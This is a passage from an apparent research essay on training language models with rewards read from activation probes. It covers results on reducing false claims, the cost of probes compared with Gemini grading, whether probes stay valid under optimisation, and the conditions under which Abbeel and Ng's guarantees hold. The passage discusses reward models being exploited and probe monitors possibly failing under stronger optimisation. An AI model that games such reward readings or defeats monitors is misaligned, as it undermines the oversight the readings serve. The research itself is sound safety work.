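2. When that probability is high, the model decides whether to keep, retract or correct the claim, and writes a short passage to do so.
3. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the model to write passages that score well.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web, supplied the labels for fitting the probes. During training, the scoring probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so training couldn't change how that copy processed a given text.

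The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model when it could choose the best of 32 candidate passages. Of this reduction, 10 points came from training the model to make fewer false claims and 13 from the corrections and retractions themselves. The other 35 came from inserting them while the model was still writing, which led it to make fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. Much of the benefit therefore depends on detecting errors, and an untrained model with the same detector also improved substantially.

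The probes captured information that the model's own ratings missed. Selecting from 256 candidates by probe produced a successful passage nearly 15 percentage points more often than selecting by the same model's ratings from 1 to 10. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards with the probes for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that using Gemini would have cost about $344,000.

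This is a success for rewards based on internal features, but not for the linear formula. The probes use attention, so the activations determine how much each word counts, and a probe's score is not a fixed weighted sum. The final reward isn't a weighted sum either, because it multiplies the probe's score by separate scores for legibility and staying on topic.

The probes' readings seem to have stayed valid during training. When the researchers used the scoring probes to choose passages, the success rate was about the same whether the probes were applied to the original model's activations or the trained model's. The trained model also made as many factual claims per answer as before, so it hadn't reduced its errors by saying less. Prasad and colleagues warn that the readings might not stay valid under stronger optimisation. Their final evaluation also used the same grader and much the same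 prompts as the labelling, although they checked samples by hand.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports a similar result. After a model was trained on preferences derived from toxicity probes, those probes still separated toxic from harmless text with an AUC of 0.977 to 0.987. Toxicity remained easier to detect in the activations than after training on a text classifier's scores. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) also treats better behaviour and continued detectability as separate outcomes. It compares linear with nonlinear probes, single probes with groups of probes, and frozen probes with probes refitted during training.

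Freezing the network keeps the reading a fixed function of the text, but that function may not measure the same concept on new kinds of text. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, robots exploited fixed reward models by moving into situations absent from the models' training data.

### What an optimist and a sceptic can each claim

An optimist would say that the hard part is mostly done. Linear readouts perform almost as well as nonlinear ones, they work on topics they were not trained on, and they have kept working under moderate optimisation. When they fail, the cause is often specific enough to fix by adding a product of features, a feature for the setting or a better label.

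A sceptic would reply that each fix comes from a person who noticed the problem. The evidence is strongest for readability, which was never the main worry about the older methods, since features such as a car's speed were already easy to read. It is weakest for completeness, because every experiment compares readings with labels that someone already had, so none can detect a concern that the labels leave out. The sceptic could add that the most successful systems use attention, small nonlinear networks or products, so they do not meet the conditions of the old theorems.

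I think the sceptic is right about guarantees and the optimist about engineering.

### Which guarantee comes back

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still holds if the true reward is exactly w·h(s), where h(s) is a frozen network's activations scaled to a fixed range and w has bounded length. A learner that matches the demonstrator's average activations will then match the demonstrator's return, even if the concepts have no names and the direction isn't unique. Zhu and colleagues' results on comparisons hold under the same condition. But this condition is the original assumption with activations in place of hand-written features, and a correlation of 0.94 doesn't establish that the reward is exactly linear in those activations.

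With an inexact reading, the guarantee includes a loss of up to 2ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the largest error in any state. Probe experiments report average errors, which can be small when the largest error is huge. We can replace the largest error with averages. Let e_E be the average size of the error in the situations the demonstrator visits, weighted by discounted visits, and e_π the same average for the trained system. The extra loss is then at most

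(e_E + e_π)/(1 − γ).

An evaluator can estimate e_E from ordinary test data, but e_π depends on what the system does after training, so estimating it requires trustworthy labels for the new behaviour. If errors lie between 0 and 1, about 600 independent labelled samples are enough to bound the average error to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. This holds whether or not the reward model is linear, and an evaluator with such labels could estimate the system's true average reward without the probe. However, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases would have a 94% chance of not appearing in the 600 samples.
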